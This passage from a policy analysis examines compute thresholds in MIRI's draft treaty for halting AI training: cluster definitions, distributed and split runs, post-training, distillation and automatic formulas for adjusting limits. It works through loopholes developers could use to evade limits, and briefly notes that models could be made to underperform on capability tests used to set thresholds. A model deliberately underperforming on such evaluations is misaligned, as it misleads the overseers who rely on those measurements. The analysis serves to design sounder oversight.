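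Ball's objection applies to thresholds for a facility or a customer. It doesn't rule out a per-run limit, but such a limit needs different measures to support it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that governments concentrate on tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. They also doubt that a treaty could safely exempt small sites, since several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. One such group would be enough to reach MIRI's limit, since 5,000 H100s at half their rated 16-bit speed could perform 10^24 operations in five days.

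### The MIRI draft's covered clusters

The MIRI draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which means more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,280 gigabytes. Separate machines belong to the same networked cluster if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between them add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
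- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Governments would have to place every covered cluster in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. They could not split clusters up to escape the rule.

The purpose of the limit is to make large runs impractically slow on chips that nobody monitors. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, which gives these times:

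| Size of run | Rule in the MIRI draft | At full rated speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10^23 | Post-training banned above this | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 | All training banned above this | 731 days | 4 years |

The full-speed times match the estimate by Scher and colleagues, who assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. The cluster limit is a weak barrier to post-training, since an undeclared cluster could reach the banned scale in a few months. Two years is also not very long if the halt lasts for decades. The training would be illegal in both cases, but the limit on cluster size would not prevent it.

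The times in the table will not change as chips improve, because an H100-equivalent is a fixed speed, but it will take less hardware to reach the limit. Each machine in the INTELLECT-1 run had eight H100s, half the limit. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s and have more than twice the memory, so each participant had a covered cluster. The Marin project planned to do 2.7 × 10^24 operations in about three months on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each the size of a large cabinet. At that rate, one system could reach 10^24 operations in about a year.

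Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own them. If the price of that computing capacity fell by 30% a year, it would be about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The rule would then cover many small businesses and some hobbyists. Raising the limit would exempt them but would also shorten the times in the table.

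The link test is going out of date faster, because distributed training needs far less bandwidth than it used to. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 gigabits a second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Typical home upload speeds would have to double almost nine times to reach it, so for now the test doesn't catch ordinary users. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates at every step. Lidin and colleagues give speeds of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Twenty such connections have a combined capacity, counting both directions, of about 12 gigabits a second, less than half the draft's threshold.

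The draft would still treat the participants as one cluster, because they were networked to perform a workload together. That clause doesn't depend on connection speed, so it should last much longer than the link test, but it is very broad. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that people could repurpose for AI, such as gaming graphics cards. Folding@home might then be a covered cluster, and governments would have to move its volunteers' machines into declared facilities. Changing the wording to "networked to train an AI model together" would avoid this, provided that "train" includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the parameters.

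*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters with more than 10^20 operations a second and links above 100 gigabits a second. The computing threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the MIRI figure. Because a cluster had to exceed both thresholds, any number of chips with slower links between them fell outside the rule.

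### What makes several computations one run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which leaves unclear how to add up computation from different places, owners or times. A treaty could instead count "all computation, by anyone and anywhere, that contributes to the final parameters, with each operation counted once". The EU's guidelines come fairly close to this for a single developer. The choice between the two wordings matters in hard cases.

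Suppose two companies start from the same small model, train it separately with 6 × 10^23 operations each, and then average the two sets of parameters. Developers call this model merging. DiLoCo does much the same at the end of every round, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether merging methods could improve that step. The two companies combine their work once, whereas INTELLECT-1's participants did so every 100 steps and Covenant-72B's every 30, but no particular number of steps between merges separates one run from two.

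Under the MIRI wording, the companies could say that they had completed two lawful runs and that merging the models was arithmetic, not training. Under the contribution wording, the merged model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the limit. But nobody breaks the rule until the merge, which takes very little computation. If both models were public, a student could merge them, and it would be odd to hold the companies responsible. The treaty could instead add contributions together only if the participants had planned to combine them. A shared starting point and identical designs would be evidence of a plan, though not proof, because many developers build on the same public models.

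The words "counted once" matter when merged models share an ancestor. If three teams each take a copy of a model that took 2 × 10^23 operations to train, and each trains its copy with 3 × 10^23 more, the total for the merged model is 1.1 × 10^24. Adding up the three models' separate totals would give 1.5 × 10^24, because the ancestor's training would be counted three times.

A pause in training is easier to deal with. Suppose a developer stops a run at 6 × 10^23 operations, waits a year and then performs another 6 × 10^23. The MIRI draft prohibits this whether the second stage continues the first run or starts a new one. If it continues the first, the total exceeds the draft's general limit. If it is a new run on an existing model, it counts as post-training and is six times the lower limit that applies there. The classification matters only when the second stage is below the post-training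 limit. With 9.5 × 10^23 operations before the pause and 9 × 10^22 after it, the developer has performed either one illegal run or two legal ones. The contribution wording removes this doubt, but drafters who use it must then decide how to treat models that developers fine-tune repeatedly.

The definition of a run should probably refer to the set of parameters that all the participants are adjusting. Defining a run by continuous operation or by a fixed set of machines would be a mistake. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a group of chips can stall and rejoin while the others carry on. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, with an average of about 17 in each round, and only the set of parameters lasted from beginning to end.

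Covenant-72B also shows that a limit on each participant would achieve little. Its 4.8 × 10^23 operations were divided among at least 70 participants, so each performed no more than 6.8 × 10^21 on average. That average is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any approval, but the whole run was 48 times that level.

When the participants live in several countries, the treaty also has to specify which government must act. Under the MIRI draft, a government may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" above the limits. The organiser of a joint run presumably conducts it, but it is unclear whether someone who supplies 2% of the operations does. If the organiser were in a country outside the treaty, member governments might have no duty to stop their citizens from taking part.

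Counting all contributions gives the size of the run but doesn't settle this question. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it forbids its members from helping anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to stop people in its jurisdiction from knowingly contributing any computation to a run whose worldwide total is above the limit.

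The approval procedure would also need attention, because it requires the American and Chinese inspectors who approve a run to be physically present at "the training facility". A company with three data centres could host inspectors at each. A run like Covenant-72B, whose participants come and go, could hardly meet this requirement, so the draft would in practice stop it even though it is within the size limit.

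## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation of existing models

Pretraining a frontier model takes so much computation that it is hard to hide, even when developers spread the work over many sites. Further training of an existing model can take far less, which makes these models the hardest case for a halt. Their pretraining is finished by the activation date, so a limit on pretraining comes too late for them. Anyone can download the parameters of many of them, and governments cannot recall the copies. A developer who wanted a more capable model during the halt would probably start from one of these.

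### How much further training adds

OpenAI's o1 and o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, so fine-tuning is no longer the minor addition that Heim and Koessler could take it to be in 2024. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Inspectors therefore can't tell from a model's pretraining how capable later training could make it.

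The effect also seems visible across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time, though the timing doesn't prove that this caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the speed-up may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works best when a grader can tell whether an answer is right.

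Comparing companies strengthens the case a little. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this second acceleration was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic, though many people credit it to AI agents helping with research. If so, each company gets one large increase in pace when it adopts the method, and a company or government that has not yet adopted it at scale when a halt begins could still get that increase.

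Reinforcement learning, however, is an inefficient way to learn. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A model might write a million tokens in one attempt, and a pass-or-fail grade gives it at most one bit of information. In pretraining, by contrast, the model can learn something from every token.

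This inefficiency makes a compute limit on post-training more useful, because the limit restricts training on long projects much more than training on short problems. DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters are public, uses 37 billion of them for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so an attempt of one million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. With 10^23 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows for post-training, a developer could train on about 340,000 such attempts, or on 34 million attempts at short tasks of 10,000 tokens each.

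It is hard to say whether 340,000 long attempts would be too few to create something dangerous. MIRI lists the effect of post-training compute on performance among the uncertainties of its approach. Some substantial projects fit under the limit. OpenRSI, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can improve on human methods of developing models, includes a reinforcement learning project on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Each run takes 20,864 H100-hours, or at most 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could finish a run in 54 days.

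Larsen and colleagues say that post-training alone might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a halt that stopped only pretraining could fail however well governments enforced it.

### The MIRI draft's limit

The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to all training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but can stop them from making large modifications to those models.

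The limit is fixed, so it is a smaller share of a larger model's training compute. It equals 3% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and 0.1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. This is strict by the standards of early reasoning models. If a company pretrained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and used 5% as much compute for reasoning training, the reasoning training alone would be ten times the limit.

Better methods would loosen a limit on further training of existing models before the halt begins, just as they would loosen the general limit on training. Developers would also be starting from better models by then, and lowering the general limit would not affect those models because they would already exist.

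Even under a very strict halt, it seems sensible to allow small changes to existing models, because people would still be using them and some would have faults. Suppose someone discovers a way to make a popular model explain how to culture a pathogen. Its developer would normally fix this by fine-tuning. A ban on all further training would leave the fault in place or force the developer to rely on filters around the model.

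### Three runs of 9 × 10^22

Suppose a developer takes DeepSeek-V3 after the halt begins and trains it three times in succession, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run is below the post-training limit, but together they use 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly three times the limit and about 8% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

The draft does not clearly settle whether a developer may split post-training into several runs that each stay under the limit. It bans "any post-training run" above the limit and defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". Both phrases are singular, which suggests that inspectors should measure each run separately. The draft also has rules against splitting up chip clusters to avoid monitoring, but no such rule for training runs, so a developer's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

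An inspector could answer by citing the definition of a training run, which includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training". A curriculum is a sequence of stages, so three stages that the developer planned together could count as one run. That argument works if the plan is written down, but it is much weaker if the developer says it decided to continue only after seeing the results of each run.

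In practice, the developer would have trouble exploiting the gap at this scale. Inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they would see the code and data for the second run and would presumably recognise the model from the first.

The gap is more serious below 10^22, where developers don't have to report runs. Thirty runs of 9 × 10^21 also add up to 2.7 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s could complete them in about 200 days at full rated speed, or 13 months at half speed. The developer could then claim to have obeyed every limit in the draft.

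A running total would close the loophole of splitting training into successive runs. The total for each model would include all training that anyone had done since the activation date on that model or the earlier versions it came from. A developer who trained a model three times in succession would have to add the runs together, but three developers who each trained their own copy would add theirs together only if they later merged the results.

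Running totals have their own difficulties:

- A company that downloads a modified model may not know how much of the allowance earlier developers have used. Inspectors could often identify the original by comparing parameters, but the comparison wouldn't tell them how many operations anyone had performed.
- A halt could last for decades. A hospital that updated its model every month with 2 × 10^21 FLOP would use up the allowance in a little over four years, and then could never update the model again.

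Negotiators could deal with the hospital's case by renewing part of the allowance each year. With 10^22 a year, a developer could still reach 10^23 in a decade, but slowly enough for inspectors to test the model along the way. If a model has no training record, the safest presumption is probably that it has used its whole allowance. That would be hard on honest hobbyists, but they could avoid the problem by going back to the original public version.

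### One model under four sets of rules

Existing laws impose duties rather than bans, but they raise similar questions. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the European Commission expects only in exceptional circumstances. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the EU treats any amount of later training by that company as part of the same model's life cycle.

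A model crosses the threshold in California's SB 53 when its original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification exceeds 10^26 operations. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York has copied this almost word for word into its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The March 2026 amendments removed the dollar figures and the clause on distillation.

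To compare the rules, imagine that company A trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP before the halt and made its parameters public. Company B then gives the model 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. B also uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a small new model on the original model's answers. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, B spends about $20 million on the reinforcement learning and $500,000 on the small model.

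| Rule | B's reinforcement learning | B's small model |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Banned, at 200 times the post-training limit | Allowed with approval, since it is a new model below 10^24 |
| EU | No developer's duties, at 22% of the original compute | No presumption of systemic risk |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Total of 1.1 × 10^26, but B probably has no duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as first signed | B spends too little to be a "large developer" | Distillation costs too little |

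In the third row, the total passes 10^26, so A would have become the developer of a frontier model if it had done the reinforcement learning itself. But the amended text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and B has used less than a quarter of it. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

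The EU rule oddly sets a lower threshold for B if B does not know how much compute A used. The threshold is 3 × 10^25 if A has published its figure, but 3.3 × 10^24 if A has kept it secret and B can't estimate it. In the second case, B takes on a developer's duties for the same work.

A fraction of the original compute is also the wrong kind of limit for a halt, because it allows the most additional training for the largest models, which negotiators worry about most. For A's model, a third of the original compute is 300 times the MIRI limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed number, treating a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. A fixed number avoids this problem, although negotiators would need a much lower one.

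The exemption for the original developer would be even worse for a halt. It makes sense in the EU because the developer's duties continue as it trains the model further. But a halt that banned only "new models", as defined by the EU's test, would let every frontier company keep training its existing models indefinitely.

Counting later training toward the total, as SB 53 does, helps only if the threshold is low enough, and most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 anyway. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face had fallen outside regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). That threshold would have covered A's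 model before B modified it.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

B's small model is an example of distillation, in which a smaller model, called the student, learns to reproduce the answers of a large one, called the teacher, often including its written reasoning. Distillation requires only the teacher's output, so customers can distil a company's model even if the company keeps its parameters private.

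Distillation also avoids the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. The teacher's developer may have had to generate a million tokens to obtain one bit of feedback, but the student can learn from every token of a successful attempt. Once one company has trained a model in a skill this way, others can copy much of that skill with far less compute.

If a developer has DeepSeek-V3 write a trillion tokens and trains a student model with eight billion parameters on them, should the teacher's compute count towards the student's total?

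| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| The above, plus writing the text | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| All of the above, plus pretraining the teacher | 3.4 × 10^24 |

Under the MIRI draft's general limit of 10^24 FLOP, the student is illegal only if the teacher's pretraining counts. Counting it is arguably fair, because the student could not have become so capable without it. But then training even a spam filter on labels from a frontier chatbot would break the ban. Training any new model on web pages might break it too, because many pages now contain text by AI models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Counting only the compute used to generate the text, as the EU does, is practical but adds little to the student's total.

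A separate clause on distillation would be better than extending the compute total to cover it. New York's original bill, for example, as published by the State Senate, defines distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model (the teacher) or its output to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could avoid this definition by making the student as large as the teacher, or by having the teacher grade the student's attempts, which is reinforcement learning and arguably not supervised. Someone would also have to test the trained student to see whether its capabilities were similar.

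How strictly the halt should limit distillation depends on its purpose. A student model that only imitates its teacher will not be the first superintelligence, so negotiators concerned mainly with preventing superintelligence could allow distillation. Negotiators concerned about terrorists running a capable model on a home computer should prohibit it.

Even the first group should worry about two uses of distillation. First, a student with a tenth of the teacher's active parameters can make ten times as many attempts during reinforcement learning within the same compute allowance. Second, a student can surpass its teacher if the developer carefully selects which of the teacher's outputs to train it on. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and the developer trains a copy on one correct solution to each problem. Generating the attempts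 takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but training on the chosen solutions takes only 2.2 × 10^20.

If only the second figure counts, the developer could repeat this 45 times before needing approval under the MIRI draft. By then it would have used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate and discard text, as much as DeepSeek-V3's whole pretraining. An inspector could argue that generating the text and training on it are one process, and the draft's definition may be broad enough to support this, but the treaty should make it explicit. Adding "computation used to generate or select training data for this model" to the definition would be enough, whether or not the developer calls the method reinforcement learning.

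### Where training ends and use begins

The MIRI draft's test is whether a computation changes a model's parameters. This is about as clear a line as negotiators are likely to find, but it doesn't cover several ways of making a model more capable.

A developer can let an existing model reason for longer, which uses more computation without any training. If DeepSeek-V3 writes a million tokens before it answers, instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computation on the question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world assumed capability came from larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo saw growing evidence that progress in pretraining was stalling. Pretraining loss has fallen quickly since then, so the stall did not last, but companies have kept the reasoning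 methods too.

Better software around a model can also raise its abilities, for example by dividing a project among many copies or having one copy check another's work. A definition of training would not cover these methods, though a government could restrict them as research. The definition also would not cover a model that keeps notes on its mistakes and reads them before the next task, even though a manager who saw the model improve from week to week would probably call this learning.

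Some future models may adjust their parameters while people use them. The draft's wording counts this as training, but whether it passes the post-training limit depends on how the developer schedules it. Suppose a service uses 3 × 10^20 FLOP a day to learn from its users. If it learns continuously, the learning is presumably one run, which passes the limit in less than a year. If it learns for only an hour each night, the developer could claim 365 separate runs a year, each far too small to report. Under a running total, both services would count the same.

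The difference between training and use also matters for inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so they can carry a model's answers but not the much larger updates that distributed training needs. This would hinder ordinary training across sites, but it would do little to stop a developer from generating text with a fixed model and training on the best of it elsewhere, because the connections would still carry text.

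A halt defined by training would therefore still let people use every existing model at any scale. In AI Futures Project's example of a company without a cap, about two-thirds of compute goes to improving capabilities. If a halt freed all of that for running models, the company could run three times as many copies. Some of those copies could develop better training methods to use after the halt, unless the treaty also restricted research.

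Scher and Thiergart expect that international agreements may eventually have to cover post-training or inference as well as pretraining. For inference, they suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre, which inspectors would watch closely. That could work for models that companies have kept private until the activation date, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

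## Automatic formulas for keeping a threshold current

Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to keep the limit on new training from loosening before the halt begins. One way is to write a formula into the treaty. Officials enter the inputs, and the result becomes the new limit without anyone having to make a new decision. Heim and Koessler contrast such "dynamic" values with the approach of the EU and the Biden order, which set fixed numbers and told officials to update them.

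An automatic formula suits two rival governments because they have to agree only once and neither can block a later adjustment. But they have to choose the formula before they know how AI will develop.

### Five rules and their inputs

In this table, T is the limit on the drafting date and t is the number of years since then.

| Rule | Limit after t years | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | T / g^t | g, the yearly gain in efficiency, which negotiators guess in advance |
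| Efficiency index | T × R(t) / R(0) | R, the least compute known to reach a reference result |
| Relative limit | k × M(t) | M, the size of the largest recent run, and k, a fixed fraction |
| Freeze at activation | The best score among models on a list made that day | The list and a capability test |
| Expiry unless renewed | T until a set date, then a default | The date and the default |

Anyone who knows the date can apply a fixed schedule. If T is 10^24 FLOP and g is 3, the limit is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. No company has to disclose anything, but the accuracy of the limit depends on the guess for g.

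An efficiency index instead adjusts the limit by measured gains in training efficiency. Suppose the cheapest known way to reach a certain test score takes 5 × 10^23 operations on the drafting date, and two years later a developer does it with 2 × 10^22. That is 25 times fewer, so the limit falls from 10^24 to 4 × 10^22. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this kind of rule to an inflation adjustment, giving the example of a limit of 10^25 operations of "2023-level effective compute", but objects that there is no agreed way to calculate that. After three years, that limit would be 3.7 × 10^23 actual operations if efficiency had tripled each year, but 4.6 × 10^22 if it had grown sixfold each year.

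A relative limit rises as the biggest developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how a regulator might apply one. Every three months, the regulator would identify the model trained with the most compute, and for the next three months it would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. They forecast that this rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the figure for a single year could be from 6 to 35. By their median estimates, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

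A steady caseload helps a regulator, but the rule would loosen a halt treaty's limit in the years before the halt. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the limit would too. If the limit started at 10^24 operations and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the largest permitted run after five years would do the work of 2.4 × 10^31 operations at the efficiency of the drafting date. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between relative and absolute thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from total compute or from closeness to the frontier. For a halt, total compute matters more.

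A relative limit could shrink every year once the halt began. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the previous year's largest run, and the largest run in the year before the halt took 10^27 operations. The limit would be 10^26 in the first year, 10^25 in the second and 10^24 in the third, because each year's largest legal run would set the next year's limit. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the limit on the largest run of all time, but then it would never fall.

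Under a freeze, officials set the threshold on the activation date. They list and test the existing models, and the halt covers any training likely to produce a better one. MIRI says a freeze might suit someone worried about job losses, since even small improvements could greatly affect employment. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it also recommends staying below today's frontier as a precaution.

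Developers would have a reason to rush models onto the list. If officials had drawn up the list in early December 2026, the limit would have depended on whether they included Anthropic's unreleased November model, which scored much higher than Claude Fable 5.2. A treaty could borrow AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for AI research and list only models that finished training at least nine months before activation, so that developers would gain nothing from last-minute runs. The rule would still need a reliable capability test and a forecast for each new run.

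Under an expiry rule, what applies if the parties don't renew matters more than the expiry date. If no limit applies, a government that wants to resume training only has to refuse to renew, but if a limit of 10^22 applies, it has to negotiate for looser terms. Between renewals the limit in effect loosens g-fold a year, like any other fixed limit, so parties willing to accept d-fold loosening need to renew every ln(d)/ln(g) years. Keeping the loosening below tenfold would mean renewing about every 2.1 years if g is 3, or every 1.3 years if g is 6.

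### A schedule with the wrong rate

Negotiators could divide the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 by three each year, using the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, but efficiency might improve sixfold a year instead.

| Years since drafting | Scheduled limit | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Work the scheduled limit permits, in drafting-date operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
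| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

The error doubles every year, because the true rate is twice the assumed one. After five years, a developer within the limit could match what a run of 3.2 × 10^25 operations would have achieved at the drafting date, which is about ten times the compute behind DeepSeek-V3. The schedule is still much better than an unchanged limit of 10^24 operations, which would permit the equivalent of 7.8 × 10^27, or 243 times as much.

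Negotiators could also guess too high. If they assumed sixfold gains a year and actual gains were threefold, the limit after five years would be 1.3 × 10^20 operations when it should be 4.1 × 10^21. The largest legal run would achieve only as much as 3.1 × 10^22 operations did when the treaty was drafted. Anyone who fears extinction would prefer this mistake to guessing too low, but it would stop a lot of harmless training and give governments a good excuse to abandon the treaty.

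### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

Even a perfectly accurate index could lower the limit until it covers small training runs. In the example, the limit would fall to 1.3 × 10^20 operations after five years. At full rated speed, 16 H100s can perform that many in a little over two hours, and a single H100 would need a day and a half. By the 6 × N × D formula, that is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, which a university student might do for a thesis.

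The draft's other numbers would have to fall as well. Otherwise, with sixfold gains each year, the ban would drop below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP after 2.6 years, and developers could do illegal runs without having to report them. If the monitoring threshold fell at the same rate, it would be 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in 81 seconds. The draft also relies on unmonitored chips needing about two years to reach the banned scale. To preserve that delay after five years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a five-hundredth of one, which many laptops exceed.

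Costs fall even faster than compute requirements because chips also improve. CNAS, an American think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, matching the run that MIRI prices at around $1 million would cost about $1,000 five years later. MIRI wants thresholds that don't interfere with non-AI computing and that people won't break by mistake. An accurate index would eventually lower the threshold too far to meet either condition.

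Negotiators could set a floor below which the limit never falls. The table shows when an accurate index would reach two possible floors and how much each floor would permit after ten years.

| Floor | Yearly gain | Years until the limit reaches the floor | Work permitted after ten years, in drafting-date operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 10^22 | 6 | 2.6 | 6.0 × 10^29 |
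| 10^21 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^21 | 6 | 3.9 | 6.0 × 10^28 |

With a floor, people will eventually be allowed to train models that the negotiators originally wanted to stop. Making the floor ten times lower delays this by only one or two years. But a ban that governments cannot enforce has much the same result, and it also makes lawbreakers of people who train small models. With an explicit floor, the parties at least know roughly how long they have to find another way of controlling the danger.

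One alternative is to reduce the number of chips. Scher and colleagues note that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need to develop superintelligence. They chose a more permissive agreement that keeps the chips. They think it would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warn that the technical situation could get worse with delay.

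The treaty could instead keep the general limit fixed and adjust each run's operation count. Inspectors would multiply the run's operations by the efficiency of its methods relative to those of the drafting date, and the treaty would cover the run if the product exceeded 10^24. A hospital using drafting-date methods could still perform almost 10^24 operations, while a laboratory with methods 7,776 times as efficient would be limited to 1.3 × 10^20. This is fairer, but inspectors would have to estimate the efficiency of every run before it started, and developers would disguise new methods as old ones. It also would not make home computers easier to monitor.

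### Measuring efficiency

To calculate an index, officials need to know the least compute that anyone has used to reach the reference result. The company that holds the record may not want to reveal it. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute alongside actual compute could expose a company's algorithmic progress to competitors. If officials had included Grok 4 in an index but missed the more efficient GPT-5, they could have set the limit five times too high.

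Even public information arrives late. Kumar and Manning used an Epoch AI database that lags new releases by a few months. Their paper appeared in April 2025, but they left 2024 out of their fit because the records were probably incomplete. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a six-month delay makes the limit 2.4 times as high as it should be.

Developers under the limit would also want officials to underestimate efficiency. They could keep a new method secret, overstate the compute behind a result, or make a model underperform on the reference task. A competitor might instead train a small model specifically for that task. Because the index uses the lowest figure, that single result would lower everyone's limit even though it reflected no general progress.

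Honest results can mislead too. If the reference result had been DistilBERT's score, DistilBERT alone could have cut the limit about 33-fold, unless the rules also counted the compute used to train its teacher model.

The parties could avoid some of this by measuring efficiency themselves. They could wait until the halt began, since the limit has no effect before then. A joint team could then train models with the best methods it could find and record how much compute was needed to reach the reference result. This would measure the efficiency of public methods but not secret ones.

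Inspectors would learn more during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect the monitored runs to keep the technical body they propose "(somewhat) up to date" with algorithmic progress and help it adjust the limits. But these runs would be limited to whitelisted techniques, so a laboratory that had secretly found a better method would be unlikely to use it in them.

The parties would also have to choose the reference task. According to Heim and Koessler, researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to use or at what point in a model's life to apply it. The choice could change the result completely. From GPT-4o to o1, for example, an index tied to pretraining loss would show no gain, while one tied to capability would show a large gain.

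The training limit also depends on how much reasoning the reference test allows for each answer. Unlimited reasoning would let a model from a smaller training run pass, which would lower the limit, while allowing none would make the index miss much of the progress since 2024. The parties would have to fix the amount in advance and accept that it might look odd ten years later.

A single test would soon become too easy, so Heim and Koessler suggest a basket of benchmarks, which could make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Officials would need to revise the basket periodically, and each government would probably argue for benchmarks that favoured its own companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called effective compute highly promising but advised against using it in regulation. They were mostly discussing laws that trigger further scrutiny, and a mistake would do more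 harm in a treaty that bans training.

### Adjusting the limit by measured capability

An accurate index might lower the limit faster than necessary. Heim and Koessler describe the rate of efficiency gains as an upper bound on how fast a threshold may need to fall, because society may get better at handling models of a given capability. For instance, faster delivery of security fixes would make a model like GLM 5.3 less dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly objects that effective compute ignores new protective measures.

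This is a good argument against strict indexing if the main danger is hacking. It is weaker if the danger is superintelligence, against which Scher and colleagues think defensive measures and gradual adaptation would not be enough.

AI Futures Project proposes adjusting restrictions according to how capable the latest models are. Under its plan for the United States, the government would measure frontier capabilities and use the results to change the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and to safety research. These measurements would reflect improvements in data and post-training as well as in algorithms, but companies would have a reason to make their models score lower than they could.

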